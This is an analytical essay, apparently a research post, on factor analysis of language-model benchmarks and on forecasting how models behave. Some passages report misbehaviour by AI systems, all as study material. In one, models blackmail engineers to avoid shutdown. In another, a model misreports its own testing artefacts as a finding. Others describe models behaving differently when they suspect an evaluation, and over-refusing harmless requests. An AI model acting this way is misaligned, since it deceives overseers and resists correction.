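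Two language models named the eight factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings, but the loadings give little support for some of the names. "Social / ethical judgment" has its highest positive loadings on a test of spotting toxic comments (0.38) and a test of general knowledge (0.33). Even the higher loading means that the factor accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance in that test. Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with rankings based on people's votes between pairs of chatbots. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factors correlated with the votes at 0.73, while a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86.

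### "Claudiness"

The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single capability index. Its paper *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index reproduces the individual scores well, and examines what the index misses. In a principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component captured about half the variance and weighted every benchmark positively. The second component, which was of borderline significance, was higher for models that were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

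The five models highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component seems to reflect what one company chose to work on, which is a reason to doubt that every direction in the scores corresponds to a basic ability. If Anthropic put more effort into mathematics, the component could shrink or disappear without any change in how language models work.

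### Whether the general factor is shrinking

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to specialise. The paper collects published scores for 39 models and divides them by period. The table shows the first principal component's share of the variance on four tests: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

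| Period | Models with all four scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. The first component's share of the variance falls from 92 to 64 per cent, but the last figure comes from only four models. With so few models, even random scores on four unrelated tests would usually give a first component that accounts for more than half the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with a sample this small, and calls the evidence for a second factor suggestive.

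The comparison between the two middle periods is more reliable. It adds a fifth test, of graduate-level science, and includes seven models from each period. The share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer attributes the fall to real divergence between the models, because those within a period were released only months apart.

It could also have happened because the later models were closer together in overall strength. Suppose two tests each measure a common ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If the ability has a variance of 9 across models, the tests correlate at 0.9. If the models are more alike and the ability's variance is only 1, the correlation falls to 0.5. Krakauer notes that differences disappear as models approach the top of a benchmark, which would have this effect.

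In the 2026 samples where one component or factor accounts for at least 75 per cent of the variance, a general factor still dominates when all the models are taken together. These samples don't refute a decline, because they mix models of different ages.

Krakauer also looks for trade-offs by removing the first component and correlating what remains. On the five tests, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that improving one skill weakens others. But the method would produce nearly the same average even if there were no trade-offs. The five tests had almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

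The pairs that stay positive are more informative, because the method doesn't determine which pairs those will be. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics correlated with coding (0.53).

### A general factor without a general ability

Spearman thought *g* was something real that causes people to do well on tests. In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same correlations can arise without it. In Thomson's model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them.

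Take 100 elements and two tests that each draw 60 at random. Each of the 60 elements in one test has a 60 per cent chance of being in the other, so on average the tests share 36. If a score is the sum of its elements, and each element varies independently by the same amount, the correlation is

shared elements / elements per test = 36/60 = 0.6

Twelve tests built this way would correlate with one another at about 0.6. The first principal component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.6)/12, or 63 per cent, of the variance, close to the 66 per cent that Ilić and Gignac found on twelve tests. An analyst would report a strong general factor even though the mind was made of 100 unrelated parts.

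Experiments could separate the two theories, though correlations can't. If Spearman is right, raising *g* raises every score. In Thomson's model, improving one element raises scores slightly on the tests that draw on it and doesn't change the others. Krakauer, following the psychologist Alexander Savi and colleagues, describes *g* in Thomson's model as an index, a number that summarises a system without causing what it does. An index can still be useful. In people, *g* predicts results at school and work, and versions of it computed from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

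### Training data, size and date

We have more reasons to expect a general factor without a general ability in language models than in people. Companies train language models on overlapping collections of public text. A model that has learned more from this text will have picked up more facts and techniques in law, chemistry and programming, even if nothing inside it connects those subjects. These facts and techniques could serve as Thomson's elements.

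Size has a similar effect. Burnell and colleagues found that all three of their factors rose with the logarithm of a model's size, with a correlation of 0.70 for comprehension. A larger model is usually better at most things, so a sample that runs from very small to very large models will show strong correlations between scores on different tests.

Release date can produce a general factor even if no skill helps any other. Suppose a company has separate teams working on coding and medicine, and its models from three successive years score 20, 50 and 80 on coding and 30, 55 and 80 on medicine. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though neither team's work affected the other's results. Epoch AI calls this kind of world "contingent", meaning that models have many unrelated abilities and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. In a "deep" world, one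 underlying ability determines performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, but points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

Researchers have tried to subtract the effect of date. In Krakauer's data, removing a straight-line trend over time lowered the first component's share of the variance on five tests from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor, and removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the drop could be large or zero.

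Much general variation seems to remain after these corrections, but they can't show whether the world is deep. Zhu acknowledges that later models really are better, so subtracting the effect of date also removes real progress. The corrections also don't remove the effect of shared training text. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. A company could run a better test by training copies of one model on a single skill and measuring which other scores rise.

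### Building size into the analysis

Kearns puts size into the equation instead of subtracting it. In the structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities then produce its scores, with some error:

scores = *L*(*w* log *n*) + error

Here *n* is the number of adjustable settings in the language model, and *w* is how strongly size affects each ability. Scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, because scores on multiple-choice tests start at the level of guessing and can't rise above 100 per cent.

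Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance, and larger language models tended to score higher on it. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

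The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the dominant factor had disappeared before size was added. Allowing for the curve seems to have split it, perhaps because each task becomes easy at a different size and an ordinary analysis handles that badly. Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor. And since factors can be rotated, one large factor in one analysis may be much the same as two medium-sized ones in another.

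Kearns also tested the structured model's forecasts, leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80 per cent of results on the omitted task to work out how it depended on those abilities, and predicted the strongest 20 per cent. This is harder than predicting a random fifth, because it requires extrapolating to stronger results than those used for fitting.

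| Forecast from | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both sets of abilities predicted far better than size alone, so the pattern of a model's scores contains information that its size does not. Kearns reports that the difference between the two sets is not statistically significant. About 70 per cent of that difference comes from a single task, working out when a person could have been free to go somewhere. Without that task, the errors would be about 0.89 and 0.99. The structured model may be the better forecaster, but this test doesn't establish that.

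### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard to individual questions from six benchmarks. It compared six possible arrangements of factors by repeatedly sampling questions, fitting each arrangement and testing it on answers left out of the fitting.

| Arrangement | AUROC on held-out answers |
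|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.95 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.73 |
| Six factors that all depend on a general factor | 0.94 |
| A general factor and six unrelated factors | 0.95 |
| A general factor and six correlated factors | 0.77 |

The most flexible arrangement, in the last row, came closest to reproducing the correlations in the data used to fit it but was one of the worst at forecasting, evidently because it had fitted chance patterns in the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer the arrangement with a general factor and six unrelated ones, which both forecasts and fits the correlations well.

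Their results also show that a forecast may reveal little about structure. The arrangement with six unrelated factors had the same AUROC as the one they prefer, although it assumes that ability on one benchmark is unrelated to ability on another, which is plainly false for these models. The false assumption did not lower the AUROC because the forecaster already had a model's other answers on the same benchmark, so the general factor would have added little.

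Even the benchmarks are doubtful as axes. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks, the flexible arrangements could still fit the data well. Many of the connections must therefore be between questions from different benchmarks.

The general factor rose steadily with model size, and this held across the people and companies that had submitted models. Hardy and colleagues then re-ranked the models by their estimated general ability, after allowing for differences in who submitted them and how they were trained. About 90 per cent of the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top tenth, but only one model stayed in the top 1 per cent. Someone choosing between two models near the top would therefore learn very little from their positions on this axis.

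### Forecasting with axes that move

Axes found in this way depend on which models are in the sample, whereas Zhou and colleagues' scales stay the same when new models are added. Some of the shifts are small. When Krakauer added DeepSeek V3 to the five-test sample, the first component turned by 6.4 degrees, the largest shift in the series. Two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99, and most models would have nearly the same position on both, although Krakauer calls this shift "the great rotation".

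Within a fixed set of models, the axes predict benchmark scores well. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tasks done with software tools, predicting each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. Zhu split the models at random, using some to fit the forecast and the rest to test it.

| Forecast from | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
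| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

The three factors predicted better than the plain average even though parallel analysis had kept only one factor. Zhu explains that a factor passes parallel analysis only if it is larger than chance would produce in a sample of 96, while a forecast can improve by using patterns too weak to pass that test. The gain was small, and the plain average did better when Zhu used forecasting methods built from decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall. The plain average provides most of the accuracy, so a forecaster who needs only a rough answer could do without factor analysis.

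Forecasts for later models are less reliable. Maimon and colleagues fitted their eight factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error rose from 0.10 for the earlier models to between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Because the scores are standardised, guessing the average for every earlier model would give an error of about 1, so the factors probably still carried useful information. Maimon and colleagues infer that the newer models had moved within the existing space instead of adding new dimensions to it. But a new dimension could also have made the error three to four times as large, so their inference is hard to accept without further evidence.

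A forecaster can limit this problem by briefly testing each new model before relying on the map. Maimon and colleagues run the model on 12 of the 44 tasks, estimate its position from those scores and predict the rest. They tested this method on 20 models, leaving out one at a time. The average error was low, and only one model, a small one with an unusual training history, had an error above their limit. If too many new models exceed that limit, they recompute the factors from the enlarged sample. This may make the forecasts accurate again, but a model's old and new positions can't be compared directly.

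## Whether a place on a map forecasts conduct in new conditions

Zhu used scores on some benchmarks to forecast scores on others. People who buy or regulate AI systems usually want to know about work and conduct that no benchmark covers. To help them, a map has to forecast what a system will do in conditions other than those its makers used to place the system on the map.

### Two models with the same index score

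Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its capability index with their results on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that two models that roughly tied on the index scored 17 percentage points apart on these tasks. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

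Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research planning. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. A score of 65 per cent means the output met 65 per cent of the items on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work.

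| Round | Model | Capability index | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index but did not improve on work tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight points on the index and 17 on work tasks. A forecaster relying on the index in November would have expected a tie.

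The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Suppose a round has 11 tasks, and the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap then has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so a gap of 17 is a little over two standard errors. The index is also inexact. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 and 164 for the two October models, two or three points below the figures in the table.

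The choice of tasks also affects the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If researchers remove the tasks that models pass, a finding that models pass none of the rest partly reflects that selection.

Comparing two models with nearly equal scores is also the hardest case for any index. Zhu's plain average of benchmark scores forecast well across models that differed widely in strength. The index may still separate strong models from weak ones on Epoch AI's tasks. In October, models with downloadable weights struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

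In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and finance, but was weak at software engineering. Its first place suggests that Fable 5.2 doesn't simply have more of some practical ability that benchmarks miss. An ability profile would have helped predict the weakness in software engineering. In Lee's breakdown of the index, the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software to Fable 5.1's 167.

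No such profile explains the gap at Epoch AI, where the models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues describe a small experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In the November round, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An axis measuring how well a model judges its own work might capture this. Anyone can find an axis that fits the last round, so its makers would have to show that it forecasts results in the next one.

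### Asking a model about itself

The easiest way to place a system on a map of dispositions is to give it a questionnaire. People's answers to personality questionnaires modestly predict their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) tested whether the same holds for language models by comparing their answers with their behaviour in tasks. Post-training made the answers more stable and more human-like in pattern, but they did not reliably predict behaviour. Assigning a persona shifted the questionnaire scores in the intended direction but had little consistent effect on behaviour in the tasks.

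Lu and colleagues found that a model's role changed how often it gave harmful answers, so personas can affect conduct. The weak point may therefore be the questionnaire. A model asked whether it takes risks can give the answer that suits its character without using anything that would guide its choices in a card game.

Part of the failure could come from the bias towards agreeing. Meyer and colleagues estimate that, because of this bias, the trait explains at most 10 to 19 per cent of the variation between models. If every item on a questionnaire runs in the same direction, the bias doesn't cancel out, and the score could correlate with behaviour at no more than about 0.32 to 0.44 (√0.10 to √0.19), even if the trait completely determined behaviour. A questionnaire with equal numbers of positive and negative items would be a fairer test.

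*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models and still found a gap between self-report and behaviour across 25 models.

Defenders of questionnaires reasonably answer that a trait should predict the average of many acts better than any single act. Measuring that average in people takes months of observation. Researchers can run a language model through the same kind of situation a thousand times in an afternoon, so they could settle the question for models with much less effort.

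### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Researchers can also place models by what they do on safety tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests. One tests whether it refuses harmless requests that merely look dangerous, and another whether it repeats common falsehoods. The study fits this curve to each benchmark:

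probability of the rewarded answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's level, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate the difficulties from the models' answers, not from a rubric, so the scale can shift with the sample.

They then ran a factor analysis on the eight levels of the 134 models with complete data. One factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance, two for 69 per cent and three for 77 per cent. They kept three factors, though one version of parallel analysis supported only two. They say they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

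| Factor | Benchmarks | What scored the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The last column suggests another interpretation, that the factors may partly reflect how each benchmark scores answers. The benchmarks in the first factor all use language models as judges, and the two in the third factor are the only ones that look for set phrases. Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet it is grouped with truthfulness rather than with the other refusal tests.

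*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It paired the questions from each of five safety benchmarks with each benchmark's scoring method and tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the questions did. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on contextual ones such as privacy or hate. Someone could check the three factors by rescoring the AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge and seeing whether the third factor still appears.

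Other studies find different numbers of axes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed one multilingual benchmark and found a single dimension common to many kinds of harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on tests of AI agents, and one of its checks retained no factor. The strongest direction in that data mostly followed two tests of general knowledge and science. These results are compatible, because models can vary in fewer ways on a single benchmark of refusals than on eight benchmarks with different aims. But a mapmaker can't treat "safety" as one axis, or assume that the three factors will reappear on another set of tests.

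Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make cautious claims about prediction. Their factors summarise benchmark scores and don't show that a model's position predicts how safely it behaves in use.

### Scales for tendencies

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes rating questions for dispositions. This can't simply reuse the ability curve, because more caution can make a model worse at helping people, while more arithmetic ability never makes it worse at sums. Models with higher levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to have lower levels on the test of harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), so a model could raise its score on the first two by refusing indiscriminately.

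One way to handle this is to rate each request for how dangerous it looks, *d*, and give each model a level of caution, *c*:

probability of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*c* + *d*)))

Suppose a harmful request has a *d* of 2 and a harmless but alarming one has a *d* of −1. A model with a *c* of 0 refuses the harmful request 88 per cent of the time and the harmless one 27 per cent of the time. Raising *c* to 2 increases those figures to 98 and 73 per cent. Refusals rise by ten points for the harmful request and by 46 for the harmless one, but an axis labelled "safety" would show only the first increase. For deception, raters could score how much is at stake in a situation and whether the model's instructions conflict.

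The formula assumes that *c* is the same in every setting. A model might be cautious in conversation but much less so when a dangerous request comes up during a programming job. To test the assumption, researchers would estimate *c* from conversations and use it to forecast how the model behaves in programming jobs.

### Equal scores from different training

Anthropic has found that the meaning of a model's score on a test of conduct depends on how the model was trained to achieve it. An earlier Anthropic study put models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older Claude models not to behave like this.

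Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but the models did no better on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

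This is a serious problem for a map with an axis for conduct in dilemmas. Two copies of a model could have the same excellent score, one because it practised on similar cases and the other because it learned to advise people. They would share a position on the map, but the first would probably do worse in an audit. A forecaster would also need to know the training history, which gives some support to Karpathy's view that a system's origin indicates what to expect from it. Alternatively, the placement rule could use only tests that the developer has never trained on, if outsiders could find out which tests those are.

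The advice training is encouraging because the model practised as an adviser and was then tested as the one facing the dilemma, so it could hardly have succeeded by repeating answers it had learned. But Lindsey writes in Anthropic's December 2026 update on interpretability that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Nobody can yet use a map to forecast which training will carry over to new situations.

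### When a model suspects a test

A forecast from tests assumes that the model behaves the same way outside them. This assumption is getting harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

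Suppose testers run such a model through 1,000 cases and see no misconduct. If all 1,000 cases resemble ordinary use, the true rate of misconduct is very probably below 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 cases show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and finding no misconduct in 40 cases is compatible with a rate as high as 7 per cent. Even those 40 may be unrepresentative, because the cases that raise no suspicion are probably routine ones with little at stake.

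A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the forecast less reliable only when the suspicion changes its conduct and is more common in tests than in ordinary use. The model may notice the test and behave as it would have anyway. It may also be just as suspicious in ordinary use, in which case the test conditions match the real ones. It is difficult to measure either how suspicion affects conduct or how much more common it is in tests.

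Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect the change from the pattern of answers. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout a test or only on some of its questions. When the instruction applied to every question, it raised the typical model's level by 1.69, enough to take a model from refusing half the time to refusing 84 per cent of the time on a question with a steepness of 1.

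Models that were extra cautious on only some questions gave an unlikely mixture of answers. A check for such mixtures caught more than 90 per cent of these models, while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of ordinary ones. It caught only 35 per cent of the models that were extra cautious throughout, because they looked like models that are simply strict. Comparing each model's new level of caution with its past level raised the share caught to 84 per cent.

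The models were following an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't claim that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them. The comparison with past results also doesn't work if a model has suspected every test it ever took, because its past level was already inflated and there is no change to find.

### Model, persona or agent

A placement rule also has to specify what it places. "GPT-6 Astra" can mean the trained model, the helpful persona the model presents in a conversation, or an agent that combines the model with tools, instructions and a memory of earlier work.

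A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software and tools around it. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful one. Suppose a company wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra could learn to use its unusual scheduling software, and that ARC-AGI-3 is a good guide to this. A forecaster who places the model on the map by its score with the standard harness will expect it to struggle with about a third of the tasks, while one who uses the score with the powerful harness will expect hardly any trouble. Both have read the benchmark correctly, but the company needs the forecast for the version it will run.

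This could explain some of the gap at Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks, each with its own set-up, whereas the agents placed in the October round had a workspace and an account. Two models could have equal index scores but differ in how well they use a workspace and an account.

A model's dispositions depend as much on its persona as on its tools. A position measured on the default assistant may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves after a company has given it a name, a sales target and a new manner. An agent that keeps notes for months is also harder to forecast, because it later follows instructions it wrote for itself that no tester has seen.

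Even a product's name is an unreliable label, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet can change the model behind the name without telling anyone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-tested 16 such services on 500 questions each, compared the answers with earlier ones, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A map could include a check like this so that a forecaster knows whether the system in use is still the one placed on it.

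### A decisive test

No test of a map has yet covered all of this. The design below tests whether two axes, logical reasoning (as Zhou and colleagues rate it) and refusal strictness, forecast what agents do in jobs that last several hours.

1. **Fix the map.** The mapmakers publish the axes, the placement tests and the formula that turns a position into a probability. They also define the unit, including the version of the model, its instructions, tools and memory. They change none of this afterwards.
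2. **Place new systems.** They give a short test to every major system released after that date. For refusal strictness, 25 well-chosen questions were enough to rank models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had held out, with a correlation of 0.94 to the full ranking. Random sets of 25 did nearly as well, at 0.90.
3. **Keep the new conditions secret.** A separate group writes the jobs, some from real work and some with a harmful request hidden halfway through. It bases them on records of ordinary use, so that they arouse as little suspicion as possible, and checks how often the agents mention being tested.
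4. **Publish the forecasts first.** The mapmakers see a description of each job, rate its demands, and give a probability for each system and outcome before any agent starts.
5. **Score every forecast.** The comparison includes all the failures and several simpler forecasts. One uses only the average result of earlier systems, another a single capability index, and a third the result of the same company's previous model.

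A suitable score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If agents succeed at 70 per cent of jobs, always forecasting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21. If forecasts based on a map average 0.18, their error is about 14 per cent lower.

The number of systems matters more than the number of jobs, because a thousand jobs done by one system test only one position on the map. Suppose the map's advantage over the best simple forecast averages 0.02 and varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 systems, the standard error is 0.01, just small enough to distinguish the advantage from luck. Versions of one company's model tend to succeed and fail together, so the researchers would need more than 25, and collecting them might take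 a year or more.

Success up to this point would justify using the map for forecasts. To support an explanation, the researchers would also have to change the supposed cause. They could randomly divide copies of an open model into three groups, then train the first on logical reasoning, train the second for just as long on something unrelated, and leave the third alone. The training examples must not resemble the jobs, because otherwise the experiment could repeat the result that Kutasov and colleagues got from training on cases like the test.

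The map then has to forecast the size of the change and where it will appear. Under the formula that Zhou and colleagues tried, raising reasoning from 3.5 to 4.5 should lift success from 38 to 62 per cent on steps where reasoning at level 4 is the only demand. Success on steps that need no reasoning should stay the same. If it rises just as much, the training has changed something broader than reasoning. The researchers could also train copies to be stricter about refusals. Those copies should refuse more of the hidden harmful requests and more harmless ones, but their truthfulness should hardly change, because strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated across models.
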